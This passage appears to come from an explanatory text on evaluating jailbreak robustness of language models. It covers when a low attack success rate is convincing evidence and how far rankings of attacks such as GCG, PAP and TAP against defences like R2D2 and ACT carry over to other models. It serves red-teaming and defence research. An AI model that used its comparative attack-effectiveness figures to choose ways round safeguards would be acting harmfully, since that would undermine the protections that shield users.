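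A low attack success rate is stronger evidence of robustness if the same attacker, with the same settings and budget, does well against the undefended version of the model, because that shows the attack works. The evidence is stronger still if the attacker knew about the defence and had time to adapt to it, and if the defended model answers harmless requests about as often as the original. Shah and colleagues came close to meeting these conditions in their tests of ACT. They trained a new attacker for each model, and it succeeded nearly every time without the defence. R2D2's 0% rate against GCG meets only the first condition.

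A ranking of attacks holds for the target, requests, budget and judge used to produce it, but large gaps can still be informative. The gap between PAP's 65% and GCG's 0% on R2D2 is far too large to be chance, so R2D2's developers can use it to decide what to work on next, but it doesn't show which attack is the greatest threat to another model. TAP beat PAP on all three Anthropic models, and both beat fixed obfuscation on the two models where it was tested, which is some reason to expect the same order on a similar model. On the seven small open models, obfuscation came first by one measure, but the people who ran that test warned readers not to trust that measure.
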